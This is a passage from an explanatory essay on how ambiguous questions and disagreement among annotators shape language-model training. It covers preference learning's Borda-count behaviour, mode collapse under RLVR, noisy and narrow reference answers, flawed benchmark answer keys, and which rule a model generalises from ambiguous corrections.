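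*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on majority labels with training on full label distributions, using three datasets and small classifiers on top of fixed text or image models. Training on the full distributions raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from about 52% to 55%, but barely changed it on politeness ratings and hard-to-classify images. It reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution on all three datasets, by 13%, 16% and 32%. (The paper reports an average of 32%, but its results table gives that figure only for the images.) On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

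In reward maximisation, the model produces an answer and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the overseer's reading and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.6q_A + 0.3q_B + 0.1q_C. Moving any probability from B or C to A raises this average, so the best policy always answers A. The average push on an answer's score is now its current probability times the gap between its own average reward and the model's. A model that starts with exactly the overseers' 60/30/10 distribution has an average reward of 0.46, so A still gets a positive push of 0.6 × 0.14 and the model moves away from that distribution.

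This assumes a new overseer each time, or many similar questions whose reference answers come from different people. If RLVR training repeats a single question whose stored answer happens to be C, the model will learn to answer C.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the objective causes this concentration on one answer and that more exploration only delays it. If two answers earn the same reward and a third earns less, training reinforces the more likely of the two good answers more strongly because the model produces it more often. They propose dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. Training can then settle where probabilities are proportional to rewards, which for Annie would be 60/30/10 again. As the table shows, that isn't obviously an improvement if each asker gets one sampled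 answer.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is β times the KL divergence from the new answer distribution to the old one. With this penalty, the best policy has a known form:

q(y) ∝ q_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the penalised reward as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from q to the distribution on the right. The penalised reward is therefore highest when q equals that distribution. If the model starts with equal probabilities and β is 0.1, the three answers get weights of e⁶, e³ and e¹, or about 403, 20 and 2.7. Dividing each weight by their total gives the rounded 95%, 5% and 1% in the table.

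*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' loss of variety mainly to the way equal steps in reward multiply the odds between answers by equal factors. Changing the strength of the KL penalty, β, would not recover the overseers' distribution, because β would have to be about 0.43 to make A twice as likely as B, but about 0.18 to make B three times as likely as C.

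The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave B 90% and the other two 5% each, the same rewards and penalty would lead to about 53% for A and 47% for B. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, however weak the penalty. A reading that was rare in the original text can therefore stay rare even if the overseers like it just as much as a more common one.

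There is some evidence that models trained with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are worse at predicting disagreement among annotators. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of annotators would apply a label to posts and chatbot answers. RLVR-style reasoning models came closer to the actual share than matched models trained on human preferences in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on items with high disagreement. Most of these reasoning models had learned by imitating the outputs of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reward.

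### Why preference training follows the Borda count

In preference training, a response that lists all three actresses can score higher or lower than a direct answer, depending on how the reward model combines raters' conflicting preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer from the set. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied. The rater's interpretation of the question also fits this definition.

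Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A Bradley–Terry reward model predicts that answer y beats answer y′ with a probability that depends on r(y) − r(y′). If y wins more often on average than the model predicts, raising r(y) improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering r(y) does. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted win rate always rises with r(y), so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

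The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random, with ties counted as half a win, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues' proof allows answers to be sampled from any distribution, as long as the two in each pair are drawn from it independently, but the Borda count is then an average weighted toward the answers developers sample most often. The assumption that the model can give any score is the least realistic, because a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this restriction can make the model rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The Borda count is therefore best treated as an approximation for real reward models.

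Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the result on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own value, while an option above 0.8 was worth either double its value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average but wins only about half of its comparisons, whereas 0.7 wins about 80%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average worth.

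A further experiment used real comparisons of chatbot responses, half of which raters had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. On harmless conversations, the combined model's accuracy was 68.2%, close to the helpfulness model's 72.6%.

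Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response, similar to the one Zhang and colleagues later tried on disputed pairs. One version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the combined data, compared with 11% and 23% in the separate halves. With the other version, ranking responses by the low end of the predicted spread cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%. These results show that a hidden criterion has visible effects on a real reward model, but they don't check the Borda ordering itself, which only the artificial data could test.

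### When a list of readings beats the most popular answer

We can add a fourth response to the Annie question, L, which lists all three films with their actresses. We assume that each rater likes a direct answer to their own reading best, then the list, then the other two answers equally. The shares of raters who mean A, B and C are a, b and c.

A beats L with probability a, because only the raters who mean A prefer it. Against B, it wins all the raters who mean A and half of the indifferent ones who mean C, which gives a + c/2. Against C, it gets a + b/2. These add up to

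3a + (b + c)/2 = 2.5a + 0.5

The list beats A with probability 1 − a, B with probability 1 − b and C with probability 1 − c. These probabilities add up to 3 − (a + b + c) = 2, however the raters divide. The corresponding total for A is 2.5a + 0.5. Dividing each total by three gives the Borda count, so the list ranks above A when 2 > 2.5a + 0.5, that is, when a is below 60%.

In a direct vote between A and the list, A wins whenever its share, a, is above 50%. So if a is between 50% and 60%, most raters prefer the direct answer, but preference training still ranks the list first. With shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, for example, A has a Borda count of 0.625 and the list has 0.667.

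The list does better as the number of readings grows, because each extra reading adds another unpopular answer, which the list beats by a wider margin than A does. With n readings and the same assumptions, the threshold becomes n/(n + 2), which is 50% for two readings, 67% for four and 83% for ten.

At the original shares of 60/30/10, A and the list tie exactly, so one extra response can put either ahead. If the sampled responses include a second wording of C, the list moves ahead, because it beats that wording 90% of the time and A beats it only 75% of the time. If the extra response is a second wording of A, A moves ahead, because it gains 0.5 wins from tying with that wording while the list gains only 0.4. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a general weakness of the Borda count. It seems likely to matter for language models, because they produce many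 paraphrases of the same answer.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization has the same dependence. Under this method, the Borda count determines which answers gain the most probability relative to the starting model. On a survey question about electric cars answered by 5,101 people, a modest shift in how often each option came up for comparison changed which option ranked first.

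Merging the votes before training changes how the reward model ranks answers. If several raters judge each pair and developers keep only the majority's choice, Halpern and colleagues explain that the model ranks answers by how many pairwise majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. With shares of 55/30/15, A then wins all three of its contests and ranks above the list. Whether the trained model names one actress or lists three would therefore depend on whether developers merged the votes, even if the raters' opinions were the same.

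*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that preference training respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This probably conflicts less with the Borda theorem than it seems to, because with one label per pair, the recorded majority is one person's choice. At 55/30/15, that person would still choose the list over A 45% of the time.

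None of these rules measures how much people gain from the list. Suppose a direct answer to the right reading is worth 1 to a user and a wrong one 0. At shares of 60/30/10, A is then worth 0.6 on average. A list is much better than A if it is worth 0.9, and much worse if users find lists tedious and it is worth 0.3. Raters would make the same choices in both cases, so the reward model would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context.

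Whether an automatic check accepts a list of answers depends on how developers write the check. One that requires an exact match with a single reference answer always rejects the list. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses several correct answers for each ambiguous question and rewards the model for the share of them it covers, while penalising extra interpretations of clear questions. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for each correct answer in a list of three. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the symptoms, the model's three answers were always distinct, while repeated samples from a conventionally trained model often gave the same diagnosis. But the list-trained model's first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the conventional model.

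### One rater with two tastes, or two raters with one each

The list is a compromise that most people can use. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, by Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), shows that preference training can also favour compromises that nobody wants. They start with a single rater who has a preference distribution p* over responses and chooses A over B with probability p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)). They prove that a reward model r trained on enough of this rater's choices recovers p*, with e^r(y) proportional to p*(y).

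The proof fails if several people supply the choices. A single rater whose preferences for Annie answers A, B and C were 60/30/10 would choose A over C in 0.6/0.7, or 86%, of comparisons. The mixed group of overseers chooses A over C only 75% of the time, because those who mean B have no preference between the two and split evenly. A reward model fitted as if one person made all the choices will misestimate how much the group's members want each answer.

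Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simulated annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot. Each prefers lukewarm coffee to the other's favorite, and the data don't record who made each choice. A model trained on their choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. When a single annotator likes both iced and hot coffee, the reward model recovers both preferences.

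The same thing happened with text. The researchers trained one small language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used them as artificial annotators for 32,768 pairs of sentences. A third model, trained on a random mixture of the two annotators' choices, produced medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator did. When the choices came from a single annotator that favored both short and long sentences, the trained model produced both.

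For the film question, "November 2001" could be the lukewarm answer. It is true of both the premiere and the general release, and an overseer who wants one exact date may prefer it to the other exact date. Unlike the list, it doesn't give either asker the exact date they wanted. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers' preferences without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

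## Whether ambiguity in labels averages out like random error

Random mistakes in labels matter less as a dataset grows, because they point in different directions and the correct labels outnumber them. When labels conflict because overseers read a question differently, more data resolves the conflict for some users but makes things worse for others.

### Why random flips cancel out

Suppose a model answers a clear question about the date of the Harry Potter film's London premiere, and each annotator who marks the answer right or wrong errs independently 20% of the time. The majority verdict of three annotators is then wrong about 10% of the time, and that of eleven about 1% of the time. A model trained on single labels can benefit in the same way if it sees many similar questions.

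Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a result of this kind for classifiers that choose between two labels. Each label flips independently, with a probability that can differ between the classes. Uneven flips can bias ordinary training. If annotators often mark right answers wrong but rarely do the reverse, the classifier will predict "wrong" too often. The remedy is to change the loss. Let e_y be the chance that a true label y flips to the other label, y′, and let ℓ(t, y) be the usual loss for prediction t when the label is y. The corrected loss is

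ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − e_y′) ℓ(t, y) − e_y ℓ(t, y′)] / (1 − e_y − e_y′)

Suppose annotators mark 10% of right answers wrong and 20% of wrong answers right. When the classifier predicts "right", the usual loss is 0 if the recorded label agrees and 1 if it doesn't. The corrected loss is −1/7 if the recorded label is "right" and 9/7 if it is "wrong". For an answer that really is right, the corrected loss averages 0.9 × (−1/7) + 0.1 × 9/7 = 0. For one that is wrong, it averages 0.2 × (−1/7) + 0.8 × 9/7 = 1. The true labels would give the same losses, so with enough data the classifier learns the same rule as it would from clean labels. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy.

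*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) states the two usual assumptions: the chance of an error depends only on the true label, not on the item, and the two flip rates add up to less than 1. If the rates added up to exactly 1, the labels would carry no information, and computing the corrected loss would mean dividing by zero.

The first assumption is sometimes stricter than necessary, because some learners can tolerate error rates that vary from item to item. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) found that a learner which minimises its number of mistakes tolerates such variation well, while one that minimises squared error tolerates only a uniform error rate. The intuition is that a learner makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the most common label for each item, and this is the true label as long as errors stay below half on every item.

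### What changes when the question is ambiguous

Now suppose the question is when the film "came out", and 70% of overseers take that to mean the premiere while 30% take it to mean the general release. Then 30% of the labels are wrong for a user who means the premiere, and 70% are wrong for a user who means the general release, including the most common label. Both users type the same words, so the question has no single true label to recover.

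A single overseer answers 16 November 30% of the time, but a majority of eleven overseers gives that answer only 8% of the time. Extra labels give a more accurate picture of what most overseers mean, but when the majority decides the answer, they also make the minority's meaning less likely to appear. Overseers who think of premieres for this film probably do so for other films too, so adding more films to the dataset would strengthen that tendency.

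The corrected loss doesn't help here. Suppose a developer estimates that 7% of all labels are wrong and corrects for that rate everywhere. The correction replaces each reward r with (r − 0.07) / 0.86, so the average reward for 4 November rises from 0.70 to 0.73 and the average for 16 November falls from 0.30 to 0.27. A correction that uses the same pair of error rates for every item can shift and stretch the averages, but it can't change which answer has the higher average if the two rates add up to less than 1. Using the 70% error rate that applies to the general-release user would reverse the order, but the other user would then get the wrong date.

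### When noisy rewards slow training and when they reverse it

The quantity in the denominator of the corrected loss also governs RLVR, where an automatic check decides the reward. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Answers that score above average then become more likely.

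Let J be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If p is the model's probability of answering wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the simplest version of the analysis gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative.

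Rad and colleagues tested this on 10,239 Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that solved about 13% of the validation problems before training. They ran each program against its tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random.

| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
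| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise with a positive J only slows learning and leaves the final accuracy unchanged, but the evidence for this is weaker because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

For the film question, J depends on which date the user means. If the stored dates for many similar questions are 70% premieres and 30% general releases, J is 0.4 for users who mean the premiere and −0.4 for users who mean the general release. The same updates help the first group and harm the second, and longer training continues both effects.

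The experiment can't show this, because the flips were random on every attempt and J was the same for every problem. An answer graded against a stored reference gets the same verdict each time. Suppose a tenth of the reference answers in a dataset follow a different reading from the user's, and the model chooses between the two readings' answers. J is then −1 for those questions and 1 for the rest. The average is high, at 0.8, but training pushes the model away from the user's reading on every question in that tenth.

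### Experiments with wrong reference answers

Some earlier work suggested that RLVR hardly needs correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe two such reports from 2025. In one, Shao and colleagues trained a model only on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark came within 5% of what they got by training on correct answers. In the other, Lv and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random and still saw large gains.

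The second report fits the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* because flipping 40% of rewards in both directions leaves J at 0.2. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers usually apply fixed rules, so their errors don't vary randomly from one attempt to the next.

They challenge the first report more directly. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that 8 were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem in a larger screening, which led them to discard 16.4% of the data. Some of the discarded answers were correct but in a different format from the reference answer. In other cases, which made up 9.0% of the data, the problem had several valid answers but the dataset stored only one, so researchers had mistaken valid alternatives for errors.

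Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that still had wrong answers. Accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. This also helps to explain the earlier optimism, because a model can improve on its starting point by learning the answer format even if it learns nothing useful from the answers.

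The loss grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all were wrong. With half of them wrong, five modified algorithms still performed 3.1% to 7.3% worse than training on clean data. One of the five corrects for known error rates, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate.

Zhu and Kang's last experiment is the most relevant to ambiguity. It uses BIRD, a dataset for turning ordinary questions into database queries. The dataset's errors come from human annotators, and Zhu and Kang attribute them partly to the ambiguity of natural language. One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 items, changing 372 of them (62%), and another checked the corrections. Across five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, training on the original sample gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one. The algorithm that corrects for error rates did not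 consistently help here either.

The experiment does not separate ambiguous questions from plain mistakes, such as a query on the wrong column. Correcting an ambiguous item also means choosing one reading, so if the corrected training and test sets followed similar conventions, some of the gain could come from learning them. Still, this is the best available evidence that systematic human errors do not average out in RLVR.

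Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a wrong reference answer affects RLVR only if the model sometimes produces that answer. If it never does, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question. They call these labels "inactive" and the ones that do affect training "active". To compare the two, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, making inactive labels from text the model was unlikely to write and active labels from the model's own wrong answers.

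With a tenth of the labels wrong, the model trained on inactive labels averaged 44.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the model trained on active labels averaged 38.2%. With half the labels wrong, the averages were 36.1% for inactive labels and 35.5% for active ones. With nine tenths wrong, the model trained on inactive labels scored 36.2%, while the one trained on active labels scored 21.7%, below its 24.8% before training.

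Inactive labels can do more harm than this. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as reference answers for every problem, their model ended up less accurate than it started. It had no correct labels, whereas Yang and colleagues always kept at least a tenth of their labels correct. A random number can also occasionally match the model's guess, which would reward guessing.

A label that answers a different reading of the question is active if the model knows the fact. When the reference answer is the premiere date, 4 November, a model that sometimes gives that date will learn to give it more often. If the model doesn't know the date and never produces it, the question has no effect on the model under RLVR, whereas supervised fine-tuning would still push the model towards that answer.

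Yang and colleagues also propose a way to repair wrong labels. Their method replaces the stored answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the most common over time and is becoming more frequent. This raised accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% when half of the labels were wrong and active. For an underspecified question, however, the most common answer may only reflect how the model usually reads the question. If a model mostly answers 16 November, the method could overwrite a reference answer of 4 November that the overseer chose deliberately.

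| Experiment | Source of the errors | Real ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random flips of test verdicts | None added |
| Yang and colleagues | Unlikely text or the model's own wrong answers | None added |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Wrong answers from the model, or random numbers | Screened out where a problem had other valid answers |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Human annotation errors | Some, mixed with plain mistakes |

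### Why several likely answers are harder to learn

If developers keep every overseer's label, a model can in principle learn that 70% of overseers mean the premiere and 30% mean the general release. But this takes more training than learning a single date. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) found that a model learns the distribution of the next token less accurately when more tokens are plausible.

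They use "ambiguity" to mean how many next tokens are likely, for example after "the cat sat on the", rather than how many ways a question can be read. A clear question can be ambiguous in this sense if its answer can be worded in many ways. The two meanings overlap when different readings of a question lead to different words or numbers at the same point in the answer.

One theoretical study examines the last layer of a language model, which turns an internal vector into probabilities for the next token. It assumes that k tokens are equally likely after a given text and finds several problems in that case.

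- The number of texts for which the layer can store the right distribution falls in proportion to 1/k.
- Representing every possible set of k tokens takes a vector with a length of at least about 2k.
- Late in training, the remaining error is roughly proportional to k, so two equally likely tokens leave about twice the error of a single certain one.
- Training on one sampled token at a time adds an error of (k − 1)/4k that further steps do not remove. It is zero for one token and 1/8 for two.

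To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text in which the previous two words determined the true probabilities of the next word. Among word pairs that occurred equally often, the models did worse when more words could follow. They tended to give some probability to words that never followed. In the film question, these would be dates on which nothing happened. Training on the full probabilities instead of single sampled words helped most when many words could follow. This is another argument for keeping all the annotators' labels for a question together.

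The true probabilities are unknown in natural text, so the researchers compared OLMo-2 1B with the larger OLMo-2 13B, which is only a rough substitute for them. The pattern was similar but less clear.

The effect is probably modest for most underspecified questions. For uneven splits, Zucchet and colleagues replace k with the exponential of the entropy, which is about 1.8 for a 70/30 split and 2.5 for the earlier 60/30/10 split over who played Annie. More training and larger models also reduce this difficulty, but they don't correct for the overseers' preference for one reading, because a model that learns the 70/30 split perfectly still favours the premiere.

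### False keys and narrow keys

An answer key can reject a correct answer because the key is false or too narrow. A key that dates the film to 14 November is false, while one that accepts only 4 November is true but leaves out the general release. Two benchmark audits from 2026 illustrate the difference. Tests and reference answers like those in the benchmarks can also supply rewards in training.

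SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in existing software, and each fix is graded with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

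In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task asked for type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so many correct fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The first kind of task has several good solutions and an answer key that accepts only one, as with the film's two dates. The second is more like asking when "the film" came out without naming it.

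The 59.4% rate applies only to the harder tasks that the audit covered. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, calls the benchmark flawed and warns that some tasks may still be ambiguous, but gives an earlier estimate of only 5% to 10% errors.

Some models passed unfair tests because they had seen the solution before. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. A high score on such tasks can therefore reflect prior knowledge of the answer more than skill.

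OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The reviewing agents could inspect the surrounding code because it often shows what a vague request means. Tasks counted as underspecified only if a solver could not reasonably infer what the tests required.

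*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers worked out by specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it had web access. Its score first appeared lower because several of its answers differed from the key. The specialists rechecked their solutions, found subtle errors and corrected them. Astra's answers matched the corrected key in all of these cases.

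The same benchmark also had answer keys that were too narrow. An automated analysis after the final runs found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one number could be correct. For these two, Chandra and colleagues kept the original answers and also accepted answers that followed the other conventions the models had used.

Bad answer keys seem common in physics benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 rejected questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. It attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark and 8 to the model.

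As with annotators, asking the key's author helps to tell false answers from narrow ones. The physicists withdrew their false answers after rechecking the work. Someone who wrote a narrow key can stand by it and still accept the other answer. For example, an overseer who meant a film's premiere could also accept the date of its general release once told about it.

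## Which rule the model applies to new questions

A set of corrections can fit several rules for answering new questions, even if every stored answer is true. Suppose people ask a model when fifty films came out. The model gives the general release dates, and one annotator changes every answer to the premiere date. The model could learn that "came out" means the premiere for films. It could also learn to choose the earliest of several dates, or to answer as this annotator would, and either rule would fit the corrections just as well. If the training data include the conversations in which the annotator objected, the model could also learn to give way when corrected.

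These rules give the same answers to questions about the fifty films but not to other questions. The first Harry Potter book, for example, came out in Britain in June 1997 and in the United States in September 1998.

| Rule the model learned | Date it gives for the book | Response when a user wrongly disputes a date |
|---|---|---|
| Film dates mean premieres | Same as before training | Same as before training |
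| Prefer the earliest date | June 1997 | Same as before training |
| Answer as this annotator would | September 1998, if the annotator thinks of the American edition | Accepts the user's date if the annotator would |
| Give way when corrected | Same as before training | Accepts the user's date |

Fifty more films would not settle which rule the model learns. Bayes' rule shows why. For two rules A and B,

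odds of A over B after training = odds before training × P(answers | A) / P(answers | B)

If both rules predict every recorded answer equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many answers there are. One answer about the book could change the odds more than a thousand answers about films. If rule A gave that answer a probability of 90% and rule B gave it 10%, it would multiply the odds by nine. Neural networks don't apply Bayes' rule explicitly, but the usual training loss has the same limitation. It depends only on how the model answers the training questions, so two models that answer them identically have the same loss.

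Which rule the model applies depends on what it learned earlier, which rules are simple for it to represent, random details of the training run, and any instructions that accompany the examples.

### Two rules that fit every sum

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset called AmbiMath to study such ties. Each training item gives two numbers and a function's answer, such as f(13, 17) = 15. The answer is always 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second, so the rules x₁ + 2 and x₂ − 2 both fit. The rules give different answers on the test items. For f(17, 5), x₁ + 2 gives 19 and x₂ − 2 gives 3.

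Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on 200 items. Each item's first number was in Chinese numerals and its second in English words, so a statement of the intended rule could identify a number by its position or by its language. None of the test questions below included such a statement.

| Training | "Use the first number" | "Use the second number" | "Use the Chinese number" | "Use the English number" |
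|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.3% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Intended rule before each item | 54.2% | 51.6% | 56.3% | 36.8% |
| Both rules in one instruction | 77.9% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Contrasting statements | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

The two plain scores add up to 100%, presumably because plain training doesn't depend on which rule the researchers intend, and they graded the same answers against each rule. The model followed x₁ + 2 about two thirds of the time. We can't tell why it favored that rule, because the first number, the Chinese numeral and addition always appeared together.

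Stating the intended rule before each training item raised the score from 34.7% to 51.6% when the second number was intended, barely helped when the English number was intended, and lowered the score when the first number was intended. This is likely because either number led to the stored answer, so the model could ignore the instruction and still get the item right. The instruction worked better when it also appeared at test time, with scores between 57.2% and 81.1%. So the model had partly learned to follow the instruction, but had not adopted the rule as its default.

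The most successful method trains on three versions of each item. One is the question alone, one begins with the intended rule, and one begins with the unintended rule. If L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the cross-entropy losses on the stored answer for these three prompts, training minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

Here λ sets the weight of the two statements together, and γ (0.1) sets the weight of the unintended one. L₀ and L₊ fall when the stored answer becomes more likely, as in ordinary training. Because L₋ is subtracted, the total also falls when the stored answer becomes *less* likely after the unintended rule.

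Suppose λ is 1 and the model gives the stored answer a probability of 90% under all three prompts. Each loss is then about 0.105, and the total is 0.20. If the probability after the unintended rule drops to 1%, L₋ rises to 4.6 and the total falls to −0.25.

When the prompt says to use the second number in f(13, 17), the model can reach 15 by subtracting 2 from 17. The minus sign penalises that calculation, which probably weakens the link between the second number and the answer. Gao and colleagues concede that their analysis doesn't fully explain why the effect lasts after the statements are removed. But the sign clearly matters, because when they trained on the same three prompts and added L₋ instead of subtracting it, accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 96.3%, depending on which number they intended.

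Subtracting a loss that has no upper limit is risky because the model can keep lowering the total by making the stored answer less and less likely after the unintended rule. The small γ and a cap on the size of each update controlled this. A safer version with a bounded penalty averaged 64.5%, compared with 97.6% for the original.

The near-perfect scores also depend on easy arithmetic. With the harder pair 2a + 5 and 3b − 2, the method reached 61.6%, compared with 10.5% for plain fine-tuning. In a more realistic test, the model diagnosed artificial clinical cases, some of which included someone's early suggestion. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training cases that had one, but always misleading in the test. Training with contrasting statements about how far to trust suggestions raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%. The same model scored 68.2% on those cases when the suggestion was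 removed, so it still relied heavily on suggestions.

The method also needs someone to think of the unintended rule in advance. For the film corrections, a developer who never considered "prefer the earliest date" could not train against it.

### Identical training, opposite grammar

Without such help, the rule a model learns can depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial English sentences. One task was to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The model could learn a linear rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or the hierarchical rule of real English, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

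Every statement-and-question pair in the training data fit both rules, but the rules give different questions for a sentence like "The unicorn that does sing doesn't move." The hierarchical rule gives "Doesn't the unicorn that does sing move?", while the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary, gives "Does the unicorn that sing doesn't move?" On test sentences of this kind, a model that always applies the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always applies the linear rule scores 0%.

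The researchers trained 80 models for each setting with the same data and hyperparameters, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the network's starting weights. In one setting, most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the opposite rule from the same examples.

Besides the ambiguous pairs, the training data contained sentences whose structure favoured one rule or the other, and the mix of these affected which rule a model was likely to learn. When only 10% of them favoured the hierarchical rule, some models scored between 80% and 100% while others scored 0%. Even when all of them favoured it, some models learned the linear rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% and mostly applied neither rule consistently. Larger models were more consistent, but the seed still influenced which rule they applied.

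Average accuracy can hide such a split. If seven out of ten models score 100% and three score 0%, the mean is 70%, the same as if all ten applied the right rule 70% of the time. A developer who trains one model on the film corrections and finds that it learned "film dates mean premieres" has weak evidence that training on those corrections usually produces this rule. The seed probably matters less for a large pretrained model, because pretraining already makes it much more likely to learn some rules than others, but few developers can afford to train one 80 times to check.

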